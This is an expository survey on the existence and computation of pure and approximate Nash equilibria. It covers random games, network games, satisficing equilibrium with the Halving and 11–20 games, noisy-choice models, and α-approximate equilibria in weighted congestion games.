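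If λ stays above some fixed positive number, the probability of an exact pure Nash equilibrium tends to 1. If λ is negative, the probability of an ε-equilibrium tends to 1 as long as λ stays above some fixed number greater than −2ε. With ε = 0.1, λ = −0.15 meets this condition. The average private value is never more than 1/2, so the conflict lowers the payoff at any profile by at most |λ|/2, and a tolerance larger than |λ|/2 makes up for that loss.

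In the zero-sum case, this means that any ε above 1/2 is enough, or about half the range of the payoffs. Below 1/2, the result reverses if players have enough actions, and the probability that a pure ε-equilibrium exists tends to 0. Payoffs at a profile average zero, so a typical player earns about 0. In a large game, the payoff from any other action is below ε with probability of about 1/2 + ε. With m actions each, the expected number of ε-equilibria is therefore at most about

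(m(1/2 + ε)ᵐ⁻¹)ⁿ,

which vanishes as n grows if the expression inside the outer brackets is below 1. That takes 3 actions at ε = 0, 4 at ε = 0.1, 9 at ε = 0.25 and 35 at ε = 0.4. The proof shows that an unequal division of the payoffs cannot beat this bound.

This failure occurs even when no two players are strongly opposed. With 1,001 players, the correlation between two players' payoffs in the zero-sum model is only −0.001. Rinott and Scarsini found in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games* (2000) that positive and negative dependence between players' payoffs lead to different limits for the number of pure equilibria. The newer result shows that zero-sum games still fail when a moderate tolerance is allowed.

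### Games on networks

In many large games, a player's payoff depends on only a few others. *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games* (Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel, 2011) studies random games on networks, where each player has two actions and a payoff that depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. The expected number of pure Nash equilibria is still exactly 1 on every network, but on sparse networks this average is a misleading guide to how often a pure equilibrium exists.

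Suppose 100 players form 50 separate pairs, and each pair plays a random two-by-two game. With probability 1/8, a pair's game is a version of matching pennies and has no pure equilibrium. The whole game has a pure equilibrium only if every pair's game does, which happens with probability (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 800. Games that have pure equilibria have almost 800 of them on average, because each pair with two equilibria doubles the total.

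A tolerance of 0.1 does not solve the problem. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, a pair has no pure 0.1-equilibrium only when all four gains in the matching-pennies cycle exceed 0.1, which has probability 2 × 0.405⁴, or about 0.054. All 50 pairs have a 0.1-equilibrium only about 6 per cent of the time, and this share falls towards zero as more pairs join. So the claim that any ε above 0 is enough is false when players have few neighbours.

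When players stand in a line instead of in isolated pairs, two neighbours rule out a pure Nash equilibrium if they play matching pennies with each other whatever the players on either side of them do. A pair in the middle of the line does this with probability 1/128. A line of 1,000 players contains 500 separate pairs, so at most about 2 per cent of such games have a pure Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that if the number of neighbours per player has a fixed limit, the probability of a pure equilibrium falls exponentially as the network grows.

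The 63 per cent chance of an equilibrium returns when players have enough neighbours. If links form at random among n players, the Poisson limit holds again once the average number of neighbours exceeds 2 ln n by a fixed proportion, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 players, 2 ln n is about 14. Below about half of ln n, which is 3.5 for 1,000 players, equilibria almost never exist, unless there are so few links that the players hardly interact. These results do not settle the range in between.

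Pradelski and Tarbush proved that allowing a tolerance ε makes a pure equilibrium likely in random games on well-connected networks. Their result requires every group of players to have enough neighbours in total, including at least c·ln n for each player, where n is the number of players. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, any c above 1.93 is enough, which means about 13 neighbours per player in a game with 1,000 players.

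### Payoffs that tie

Ties make pure equilibria more common, because an indifferent player has no regret. Amiet and colleagues studied n-player games with two actions per player, in which any two payoffs tie with probability t. The expected number of pure Nash equilibria is (1 + t)ⁿ, and when n is large the actual number is nearly always close to this. If every payoff is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, t is 1/2 and the number grows like 1.5ⁿ. The probability of a strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by switching, goes to zero as n grows.

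Pradelski and Tarbush studied how the coarseness of payoffs affects how often games have a pure equilibrium, drawing each payoff from the whole numbers 1 to R. If R grows faster than the number of players, 63 per cent of games have a pure equilibrium in the limit. If R grows more slowly, nearly all do. With 100 players, two actions each and R = 100, the expected number of pure equilibria is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and the Poisson approximation gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one.

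The tolerance ε can also represent players who optimise exactly but perceive payoffs with limited precision, as if they were rating outcomes on a scale. If payoffs are uniformly distributed over a range of length 1, a scale with R points has about the same effect as a tolerance of 1/(2R).

### From random games to real ones

These theorems concern almost all games in a particular model, but the games people face are not drawn from that model. Some common structures make a pure equilibrium more likely. Stanford's *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* studies random two-player games in which the players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. As the number of actions grows, the probability of a pure equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/e^1.5, or about 78 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without the symmetry. Amiet and colleagues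 also cite a 2008 result by Takahashi that the expected number of pure equilibria is much higher in two-player games when each player's best response increases with the other's action.

Direct conflict has the opposite effect. In a two-player zero-sum game, a pure equilibrium is an outcome where Row's payoff is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. When each player has ten actions and payoffs are random, only about 1 game in 9,000 has one, and the probability tends to zero as the number of actions grows.

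In the independent model, each player also affects the others more strongly than in most large games. If one of a thousand players switches actions, the model draws a new payoff for everyone else, as if one extra car could jam a clear road or clear a jammed one. In traffic, markets and elections, one person usually changes little. Azrieli and Shmaya proved that every game of this kind has a pure ε-equilibrium if each player's influence is small enough.

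Pradelski and Tarbush point out that these small-influence games have measure zero in their model, so a result about almost all random games need not hold for them. Exact structure, such as a payoff that depends only on how many others choose each action, has probability zero when payoffs are continuous. Even approximate structure is extremely rare. With ten players, two actions each and payoffs uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that no player can ever change another's payoff by more than 0.1 is below 1 in 10³⁶⁰⁰.

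In a random game, ε-equilibria exist because there are so many profiles that a few satisfy everyone by chance, whereas in a small-influence game they exist because the others' choices partly average out. This difference also affects whether anyone can find them. *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007) gives a polynomial-time method for finding an approximate pure equilibrium in games with many players and few actions, where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action. The error shrinks in proportion to each player's influence.

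## Satisficing equilibrium: playing one of the best few actions

A satisficing equilibrium limits how many better actions each player passes up, whereas an ε-equilibrium limits how much payoff each player gives up and so depends on the units of the payoffs. The rank of player i's action at a profile a is one plus the number of i's actions that would earn i strictly more against the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. A best response has rank 1, and tied actions share a rank. The profile a is a satisficing equilibrium with respect to k₁, …, kₙ if every player i's action has rank at most kᵢ. If every kᵢ is 1, this is a pure Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, a (2,2)-satisficing equilibrium is a profile at which each player uses their best or second-best action against the other's.

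In rock–paper–scissors, a winning action has rank 1, a tying action rank 2 and a losing action rank 3, so the three ties are the (2,2)-satisficing equilibria. They are also the pure ε-equilibria when ε is at least 1 but below 2. Unlike ε-equilibria, satisficing equilibria stay the same under any change to the payoffs, such as a change of units, that preserves each player's ordering of the outcomes.

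The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people look for an option that is good enough. Someone might settle for one of their k best options for several reasons. A person who overlooks one option and picks the best of the rest always gets their first or second choice. Someone else may take the second-best option on purpose to avoid looking greedy.

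Pradelski and Tarbush derive the equilibrium concept from this account of individual choice and two consistency conditions that Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs used in 1996 to characterise Nash equilibrium. The first condition is that if we fix some players' actions in a solution, the remaining players' actions must be a solution of the smaller game. The second is that a profile that passes this test for every smaller group of players must be a solution of the whole game. If a person choosing alone may pick any of their k best options, only satisficing equilibrium meets both conditions. So a rule that discards some satisficing equilibria as implausible must break one of the conditions.

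### The Halving game

Pradelski and Tarbush illustrate the concept with a game in which two players each request between 1 and 10 marbles and normally receive what they ask for. There are two exceptions. A player who requests exactly half of the other's request, rounded down, gets 11 marbles and leaves the other with none. And if one player requests 1 and the other more than 5, they get 1 and 4. These are the best replies to each request:

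| The other player requests | Best reply | Second-best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 or 9 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 4, or anything from 6 to 10 |

In an equilibrium, each request must be an acceptable reply to the other. If only best replies are acceptable, no pair is an equilibrium, because the best reply to 10 is 5, to 5 is 2, to 2 is 1, and to 1 is 5. If second-best replies are also acceptable, (10,10) is the only equilibrium. Each player then receives 10 marbles and could have had 11 by requesting 5, so (10,10) is also a pure 1-equilibrium, and the only one.

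The Halving game distinguishes satisficing from level-k reasoning, a popular model of how people think in unfamiliar games. A level-1 player guesses how an unreflective opponent would act and plays the best reply. A level-2 player plays the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In this game, anyone who reasons to level 2 or beyond requests 5 marbles or fewer, whatever the initial guess about the unreflective opponent.

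### When a satisficing equilibrium exists

Some games have no satisficing equilibrium even when players will accept any action except their worst. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three players, numbered 1 to 3, each choose 0, 1 or 2. Each player adds the three choices to their own number, divides by 3 and earns the remainder. The players' totals are always three consecutive numbers, so one player earns 0, another 1 and another 2. The player who earns 0 would do better with either of their other actions, so at every profile somebody is playing their worst action.

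Pradelski and Tarbush found that the smallest k that guarantees an equilibrium in every game with n players and m actions each is m − ⌈m/n⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten actions each, this is 6 for two players and 7 for three. With ten or more players it is 10, which allows players to choose any action.

A counting argument proves the guarantee. When two players have ten actions each and k = 6, each player rejects at most 40 per cent of the profiles, so at least 20 per cent are acceptable to both. When k = 5, each player can reject half of the profiles, and together they can reject all of them.

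Such failures are rare among random games with many players. Suppose each player's ranking of the outcomes is random and independent of the others'. In a game with M profiles, the probability that everyone plays a best response at a given profile is 1/M. The probability that a particular player is at their second-best action and everyone else is at their best is also 1/M. With n players, a profile can therefore have at most one player at second-best and the rest at best in n + 1 ways, so the average game has n + 1 such profiles. Pradelski and Tarbush proved that the number of these profiles is approximately Poisson, and that the share of games with none falls exponentially with the number of players. With 30 players and three actions each, their bound implies that at least 99.8 per cent of games have at least one such profile, while only about 63 per cent have a pure Nash equilibrium.

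The player who plays a second-best action varies from game to game. If we name that player in advance, games have 2 suitable profiles on average, and a share of 1 − 1/e², or about 86 per cent, have at least one. The same calculation applies to a mediator who can dictate one player's action and wants everyone else to play a best response. If the controlled player has m actions, the mediator can succeed in about 1 − e⁻ᵐ of large games, which is over 99 per cent when m is 5.

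These results cover games in which every player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, and they can fail when players interact with only a few others. Suppose 100 players are split into 50 separate pairs, each playing a random two-by-two game. On average, about six pairs have a game like matching pennies, with no pure equilibrium, and letting one player use a second-best action resolves only one of them. Only about 1 per cent of these 100-player games therefore have a profile at which at most one player is not playing a best response.

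Satisficing equilibria also exist in every game that Pradelski and Tarbush call an approximate ordinal potential game. In such a game, one shared ordering of the profiles roughly matches every player's own ranking. For each player i, an action's true rank can be worse than its rank under the shared ordering by at most kᵢ − 1. At a profile at the top of the shared ordering, every player's action has rank 1 under that ordering, so its true rank for player i is at most kᵢ. The profile is therefore a satisficing equilibrium.

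Rock–paper–scissors passes this test at k = 2, even though its improvements form a cycle and so it has no ordinary potential. One shared ranking that works puts the three ties above the other six outcomes, which it treats as equal. A tie has shared rank 1 and true rank 2 for both players. Every other outcome has shared rank 2, and its true rank is 1 for the winner and 3 for the loser, so no true rank is more than one place worse than the shared rank.

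### How much it rules out

If a player has m actions and no ties, exactly one of those actions is their worst against any given choice by the others. Even the most permissive version of the concept, which forbids only worst actions, therefore excludes at least 1/m of the profiles. It usually excludes far more in large games. In a random game with 20 players and five actions each, only about 1.2 per cent of profiles have nobody playing their worst action. If everyone must play one of their two best actions (k = 2), the share is about 1 in 91 million.

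Even when these shares are small, the number of equilibria can be very large. The 20-player game has about 95 trillion profiles, and the expected number of equilibria at k = 2 is 2²⁰, or about a million. A player who knew the concept and the whole game would still have little idea which action to take.

When each player has only two actions, every action is a player's best or second-best, so every profile is a satisficing equilibrium with k = 2, including all four in matching pennies. The version that lets only one player use a second-best action can still rule out profiles in these games, because everyone else must play a best response. Ties can also make every profile an equilibrium. In Shapley's game, a player who earns 0 could earn 1 with exactly one other action, so the player's current action has rank 2, and all nine profiles are (2,2)-satisficing equilibria.

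### Reaching one by trial and error

Pradelski and Tarbush also study whether players who adjust their actions over time reach a satisficing equilibrium. In their top-k response dynamic, a random set of players is active at each step and the rest repeat their last action. An active player picks at random from their k best replies to the others' last actions. But a player who was content when last active repeats their action if nobody else has changed theirs since.

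Suppose two players follow this rule in the Halving game with k = 2, starting from requests of 5 and 2. The first player is getting nothing, and their two best replies to 2 are 1 and 10. Suppose they pick 10. The second player's two best replies to 10 are 5 and 10, and if they also pick 10, play reaches the equilibrium (10,10). The first player now reconsiders, because the second player has moved, and may switch to 5. If they choose 10 again, neither player has a reason to reconsider, and play stops. If they switch, play continues, but from every profile some sequence of moves leads to (10,10), so play eventually stops there with probability 1.

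The convergence theorem extends this to nearly all games with many players and a fixed cap on the number of actions. If every kᵢ is at least 2, then with probability 1 the dynamic reaches a satisficing equilibrium from any starting profile and stays there. The share of games in which this fails shrinks exponentially with the number of players.

The proof starts from an equilibrium in which everyone plays their best or second-best action. It then changes the rankings of those playing their second-best action so that the profile becomes a pure Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game. Johnston, Savery, Scott and Tarbush showed in 2023 that in nearly all large games with a pure Nash equilibrium, a chain of best responses leads to it from every other profile. Every step of this chain except the last is also a best response in the original game, and the last is a best or second-best response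 there. The dynamic therefore always has some chance of following the chain.

Each player needs to know only their own ranking and what the others did, so the dynamic is uncoupled. But the theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. A long chain of moves, each requiring the right player to be active and choose the right reply, may take a very long time to occur by chance.

### Finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium

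Ahunbay and colleagues, including Pradelski and Tarbush, proved that weaker demands on the players do not, in general, make a solution easier to compute. They consider games described by a short program that calculates payoffs, because a full payoff table for many players would be too long to write out. Deciding whether such a game has a profile at which nobody plays their worst action is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is equally hard, and the same is true for every level of satisficing in between.

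The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. Each true-or-false variable becomes a group of m players with m actions each. If the groups' actions encode a solution to the puzzle, everyone earns a large bonus. Otherwise, each group plays a version of the remainder game above, in which at least one player always plays their worst action. Finding a profile in which nobody plays their worst action therefore requires solving the puzzle. In potential games a suitable profile always exists, but Ahunbay and colleagues show that finding one is as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium.

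They also identify cases in which it helps to require only that players avoid their worst action. If each player has 28 actions and a payoff that depends on at most three neighbours, a profile in which no one plays a worst action always exists, and a randomised algorithm finds it quickly. Deciding whether such a game has a pure Nash equilibrium remains NP-complete. The problem also becomes easy if some players can be left out. With ten actions each, a few random draws are likely to produce a profile in which at least 90 per cent of players avoid their worst action. Requiring a higher share makes the problem NP-hard. If players must instead play a best response, the cut-off is 10 per cent.

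These are worst-case results, so they do not contradict the convergence theorem, which covers nearly all games. However, they mean that no fast method is likely to work for every game that a short program can describe.

### What players must know, and how to test the concept

An action profile is a satisficing equilibrium if every player is content with any of their k best actions, knows what the others are doing, and can tell that their own action is among their k best. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs or how the others reason. These conditions nearly restate the definition, and the most demanding is knowing the others' actions. Players can learn those actions if they announce their choices before acting, receive a recommended profile from a mediator, or play repeatedly.

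Pradelski and Tarbush also give a test of whether observed choices fit the concept when the players' rankings are unknown. The data must show what each player chose from several different sets of available actions. The test takes one player at a time and keeps the others' actions fixed. It first puts every action the player never chose at the bottom of the ranking. It then repeatedly adds a chosen action to this bottom group if, each time the player chose it, at most k of the available actions, including itself, were still unplaced. If every action is eventually placed, some ranking explains the choices.

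For example, suppose a player picks A when only A and B are available, and B when A, B and C are available. The player can't always be picking the best action, because A would have to rank both above and below B. With k = 2, the test ranks C last and then places A and B, so choosing from the best two explains the data. The test can find the smallest k that fits the data in a reasonable amount of time, but we learn nothing from it about a player who makes only one choice, because that choice could have been their favourite.

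### The 11–20 game

When payoffs are known, a single choice can be informative. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) asked 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University to request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each student received the amount requested, plus another 20 shekels for requesting exactly one shekel less than a randomly matched opponent.

The best reply to any request above 11 is to ask for one less, and the second-best is to ask for 20. The best reply to 11 is 20, and the second-best is 19. No two requests are best replies to each other, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium. The (2,2)-satisficing equilibria are (20,20), (20,19) and (19,20). At (20,20), each player gets 20 shekels but could have had 39 by asking for 19 instead.

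Pure ε-equilibria first appear at the opposite end of the range, at (12,11) and (11,12) when ε = 8. The player who asks for 11 gets 31, the most they can earn against 12, while the other gets 12 and could have had 20. Raising ε to 9 adds (11,11), and no other pair qualifies until ε reaches 18. (20,20) qualifies only once ε reaches 19, which also admits every other pair of equal requests and every pair of requests that differ by one.

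The mixed Nash equilibrium puts half its weight on requests of 15 and 16. Only 7 per cent of the students chose either:

| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Satisficing at k = 4 allows requests from 17 to 20, and 80 per cent of the students chose a request in this range. But an equilibrium is a pair of requests, so a fairer test is how often the requests of two randomly drawn students form an equilibrium.

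| Concept | Pairs allowed, out of 100 | Share of student pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, k = 2 | 3 | 2% |
| Satisficing, k = 3 | 8 | 14% |
| Satisficing, k = 4 | 15 | 54% |
| Pure 8-equilibrium | 2 | 0% |
| Pure 19-equilibrium | 28 | 54% |

At k = 2, satisficing equilibrium does slightly worse than picking three pairs of requests at random. At k = 4, it accounts for as many student pairs as a tolerance of 19 does, while allowing about half as many outcomes. Both settings benefit from hindsight, since the theory gave no reason to choose k = 4 before the data came in.

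The students' explanations also suggest a different process. Almost all of those who chose 17, 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning. For example, a student might expect many people to ask for 20 and others to respond by asking for 19, and so ask for 18. These students were trying to find the best reply to a guess about the others, and often guessed wrong. Only 6 per cent of the students chose 20. They came closest to satisficing, typically because they saw little chance of winning the bonus and preferred a certain 20 shekels.

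Arad and Rubinstein gave 72 other students a version in which a request of 20 also wins the bonus against a request of 11. Since 20 was already the best reply to 11, no ranking changes. So for every k, the satisficing equilibria stay the same, as does the mixed equilibrium. The share of students who chose 19 rose from 12 to 47 per cent, and the share of random pairs that form a (2,2)-satisficing equilibrium rose from 2 to 14 per cent. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the change made 20 a more obvious starting point, so more students expected it and undercut it.

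In a further version, a request of 20 earns 20, every other request earns 17, and undercutting by one still earns a bonus of 20. Against any request above 11, undercutting by one is the best reply and earns 37, a request of 20 earns 20, and all other requests tie for third. Against 11, a request of 20 is the best reply and all other requests tie for second. All 100 pairs are therefore (3,3)-satisficing equilibria, so the concept excludes no pair unless k is 2 or less.

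### Models with noisy choice

Other models of imperfect play also drop exact optimising, but they predict the probability of each action. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced one such model, quantal response equilibrium, in 1995. Players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, and each correctly anticipates the others' mistakes. The most common version gives each action a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 players choose all actions with equal probability, and as λ grows their play approaches a best response.

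Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, give a simple example:

| | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: D** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

D is better for Row and R is better for Column whatever the other player does, so (D,R) is the only Nash equilibrium. In the quantal response equilibrium at λ = 1, Row plays U about 24 per cent of the time and Column plays L about 7 per cent of the time. Every action has a positive probability at any finite λ, so no pure Nash equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium. By contrast, every pure Nash equilibrium is a satisficing equilibrium.

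In a sampling equilibrium, which Osborne and Rubinstein proposed in 1998, each player tries every action once against a random draw of the others' behaviour and then adopts whichever did best. In a version of matching pennies where heads–heads pays Row 3 instead of 1, the Nash equilibrium has Row showing heads half the time and Column a third of the time. If players toss a coin when two actions do equally well, the sampling equilibrium has Row showing heads about 56 per cent of the time and Column about 44 per cent. The Nash equilibrium is not a sampling equilibrium here. If Column shows heads a third of the time, Row's trial of heads does better than the trial of tails with probability 1/3 and ties with it with probability 2/9, so Row adopts heads with probability 4/9 instead of 1/2.

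M equilibrium drops the precise formula. It requires only that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and that their beliefs about the others, even if wrong, rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. Each M equilibrium is a set of probabilities. In the two-by-two game above, any combination in which Row plays D more than half the time and Column plays R more than half the time qualifies. Goeree and Louis proved that every finite game has an M equilibrium and that Nash equilibria lie at the limits of these sets, although an M equilibrium may contain none. According to *S Equilibrium* (2023), the sets can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

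### What a rank leaves out

Satisficing equilibrium depends on how a player's actions rank, not on how much payoff the player gives up by not choosing the best one. If the bonus in the 11–20 game were 20 million shekels, (20,20) would still be a (2,2)-satisficing equilibrium, although hardly anyone would knowingly pass up the bonus. Pradelski and Tarbush therefore treat satisficing and pure ε-equilibrium as distinct concepts, and neither implies the other.

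Ranks also depend on how finely the game divides the choices. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two players each claim between $2 and $100 in whole dollars. If the claims are equal, each player receives that amount. If they differ, the player who claimed less receives the lower claim plus $2, and the other receives the lower claim minus $2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2, but people in experiments mostly claim large amounts. Every pair of equal claims is a (2,2)-satisficing equilibrium, because only undercutting by exactly one dollar pays more than matching. The concept therefore allows high claims, but it gives no reason to expect claims of $100 rather than $50.

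Now suppose the players can claim amounts in cents instead of whole dollars. If both claim $50, each would do better with any claim from $48.01 to $49.99, so matching falls from rank 2 to rank 200. The most a player could gain by changing their claim rises only from $1 to $1.99.

Adding or copying actions has similar effects. If matching pennies gains a third action that costs its user 999 coins and pays the other player nothing, the four original outcomes remain (2,2)-satisficing equilibria, but the condition is no longer trivial, because it rules out the new action. If rock–paper–scissors gains a second paper action identical to the first, two actions beat rock. A tie at rock then has rank 3 and is no longer a (2,2)-satisficing equilibrium, while ties at paper and scissors still are. A sensible kᵢ therefore depends on how the analyst lists the actions, and Pradelski and Tarbush leave a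 theory of how to set it to future research.

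## Approximate equilibria in congestion games and auctions

For costs such as travel time, a tolerance proportional to the cost often makes more sense than a fixed one. Saving five minutes matters on a ten-minute trip but hardly at all on a ten-hour one. An action profile a is an α-approximate equilibrium, where α is at least 1, if for every player i and every action x open to i,

Cᵢ(a) ≤ α · Cᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ),

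where Cᵢ is player i's cost. If α = 1.1 and a driver's trip takes 33 minutes, no other route takes that driver less than 30. At α = 1 the condition defines a pure Nash equilibrium.

The ratio is the same in minutes as in seconds, and adding a terrible route that nobody takes does not change it. But it depends on what counts as zero. If we also count an hour that every driver spends loading the car, trips of 33 and 30 minutes become 93 and 90 minutes, and the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.03. The ratio is meaningless if costs can be positive in some outcomes and negative in others.

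### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game, players share resources, such as roads, and each action is a set of those resources, such as a route. The cost of a resource depends on its load and never falls as the load rises. A player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources they use. If all players have the same weight, the load is the number of users.

Rosenthal proved that every congestion game with equal weights is a potential game. The potential is the sum, over all resources, of each resource's cost at one user, at two users, and so on up to its current number of users. A player who leaves a resource with k users removes the cost at k from the sum, which was the player's cost there. A player who joins a resource adds its cost at the new number of users, which is the player's new cost there. A move therefore changes the potential by the same amount as the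 mover's cost, so a profile with the lowest potential is a pure Nash equilibrium.

Rosenthal's argument can fail when players have unequal weights, because it treats whichever player moves as the last to arrive, and so works only if the order of arrival makes no difference. For example, a lorry of weight 2 and a car of weight 1 might share a road whose cost is the square of the total weight. The vehicles are added one at a time, and each contributes its weight times the cost on its arrival. If the lorry comes first, the sum is 2 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 17. If the car comes first, it is 1 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. If the cost instead equals the total weight, both orders give 7. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) notes that with unequal weights, a potential exists only for exponential costs and affine costs (linear plus a constant).

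### A game with a lorry and a car

Suppose there are two tunnels, A and B, and two bridges, P and Q. A load of x causes a delay of 9x minutes in a tunnel and 2x² minutes on a bridge. The lorry, which weighs 2, can take A and P or B and Q. The car, which weighs 1, can take A and Q or B and P. Each cell gives the lorry's total delay first.

| | Car: A and Q | Car: B and P |
|---|---|---|
| **Lorry: A and P** | 35, 29 | 36, 27 |
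| **Lorry: B and Q** | 36, 27 | 35, 29 |

The two vehicles always share either one tunnel or one bridge. Sharing a tunnel adds 9 minutes to the lorry's trip and sharing a bridge adds 10, so the lorry prefers to share a tunnel. Sharing a tunnel adds 18 minutes to the car's trip and sharing a bridge adds 16, so the car prefers to share a bridge. Either vehicle can change what they share by switching routes, so one of them always wants to switch, and the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. If both vehicles weighed 1, sharing a tunnel would add 9 minutes to each trip and sharing a bridge would add 6, so neither would want to switch when they shared a bridge.

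When the vehicles share a bridge, the lorry can cut its delay from 36 minutes to 35, a factor of 1.029. When they share a tunnel, the car can cut its delay from 29 minutes to 27, a factor of 1.074. The smallest α for which this game has an α-approximate equilibrium is therefore 36/35.

### How much tolerance is enough

Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019), in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies*, proved that a d-approximate equilibrium always exists when the costs are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients. They used an approximate potential, a function that falls whenever a player's switch cuts their cost by more than a factor α but may rise after smaller improvements.

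For a road whose cost is the square of its load, their function is a third of the cube of the load plus two-thirds of the sum of the cubes of the users' weights. Suppose a user of weight w leaves, and the remaining users together weigh x times as much. The function falls by w³(1 + x + x²), while the user's cost on that road, multiplied by w, was w³(1 + x)². Dividing the weighted cost by the fall gives

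1 + x/(1 + x + x²),

which is never below 1 and peaks at 4/3 when x = 1. So when a player changes route, the function falls by at least three-quarters of the weighted cost on the roads they leave, and rises by at most the weighted cost on the roads they join. Any switch that cuts a player's cost by more than a factor of 4/3 therefore lowers the function. Players who make only such switches must eventually stop, and they stop at a 4/3-approximate equilibrium. For costs of degree d, the same ratio lies between 1 and d.

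The lorry game is the smallest in a family of games that each have one heavy player and any number of light ones. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) uses this family to show how much tolerance can be necessary. For large degree d, some of these games have no α-approximate equilibrium for any α below √d/(2 ln d). At degree 100, for example, a game with 20 light players, each about 2 per cent of the heavy player's weight, has none for any α below 2.

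They needed many players because every game with n players has an n-approximate equilibrium, whatever the cost functions. When a player switches, another player's cost can rise only on resources that the mover joins, so it rises by at most the mover's new cost. The total cost of all n players therefore rises by at most n times the mover's new cost, minus the mover's old cost. If the switch cuts the mover's cost by more than a factor of n, the total falls, so no player can make such a switch from the profile with the lowest total.

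| Type of congestion game | An equilibrium always exists at α = | Some games have none for α below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, any costs | 1 | – |
| Unequal weights, linear costs | 1 | – |
| Unequal weights, degree 2 | 1.33 | 1.054 |
| Unequal weights, degree 3 | 1.78 | 1.107 |
| Unequal weights, degree 4 | 2.33 | 1.153 |
| Unequal weights, large degree d | d | √d/(2 ln d) |
| Unequal weights, any costs, n players | n | about n/ln n |

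For polynomial costs, the gap between √d and d remains open. Caragiannis and Fanelli conjecture that their technique cannot give a factor below d.

The necessary tolerance also depends on how unequal the weights are and how crowded the resources get. If no player weighs more than W times as much as another, a result from Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, guarantees an equilibrium at

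α = 2W(d + 1)/(2W + d + 1).

With costs of degree 9 and weights that differ by at most a factor of 2, this is about 2.9, compared with 5.8 from Caragiannis and Fanelli's formula for arbitrary weights. α can also be smaller when resources are crowded, because each player then has little effect on the load. With quadratic costs, the expression above keeps α below 1.05 if, on every resource, the other players' total weight is always at least 20 times that of any one player. With infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect, *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* shows that a potential exists even when weights are unequal, once each player's costs are multiplied by their weight.

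For any α at which some game of degree d has no α-approximate equilibrium, deciding whether a given game of that degree has one is NP-complete. Christodoulou and colleagues proved this by combining a game that has no such equilibrium with one whose players simulate a logic circuit. If some input makes the circuit output "true", the player who represents the output uses every resource of the first game. Those resources become so costly that the first game's players switch to a separate safe option, and the combined game has an equilibrium. If no input makes the circuit output "true", the first game is unaffected, so the combined game has no equilibrium.

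### Finding an approximate equilibrium

An approximate equilibrium can be hard to find even when one is known to exist, because players who improve one at a time may need an exponential number of moves. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, gave an algorithm for polynomial costs of degree d that controls the order of the moves. It first replaces the game with a similar one that has a potential function and whose costs are between 1 and d! times the original costs. With quadratic costs, for example, the square of a resource's load becomes the square of the load plus the sum of the squared weights of the players using that resource.

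The algorithm then divides the players into bands by their current cost and works down from the highest-cost band. In each phase, players above a cost boundary may move only if they cut their cost by more than a large factor p, while players in the band just below it may move for almost any improvement. When nobody can make a permitted move, the algorithm permanently fixes the routes of everyone above the boundary, lowers the boundary by one band and starts the next phase.

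The players in the lower band have almost settled by the time their own phase begins, so their remaining moves barely affect the players with fixed routes. Each move also lowers the potential by at least a set share of the cost at the band's lower edge, which keeps the number of moves manageable.

The factor p must be slightly larger than the highest possible ratio between the potential of a nearly settled profile and the lowest potential of any profile. With linear costs this ratio is at most (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618, and the algorithm finds an equilibrium with α just above that. An exact equilibrium always exists in this case, so the whole factor comes from requiring a fast algorithm. With quadratic costs, the guaranteed α is about 216, although an equilibrium with α = 4/3 exists. For polynomial costs of degree d, the guaranteed α grows roughly like d²ᵈ.

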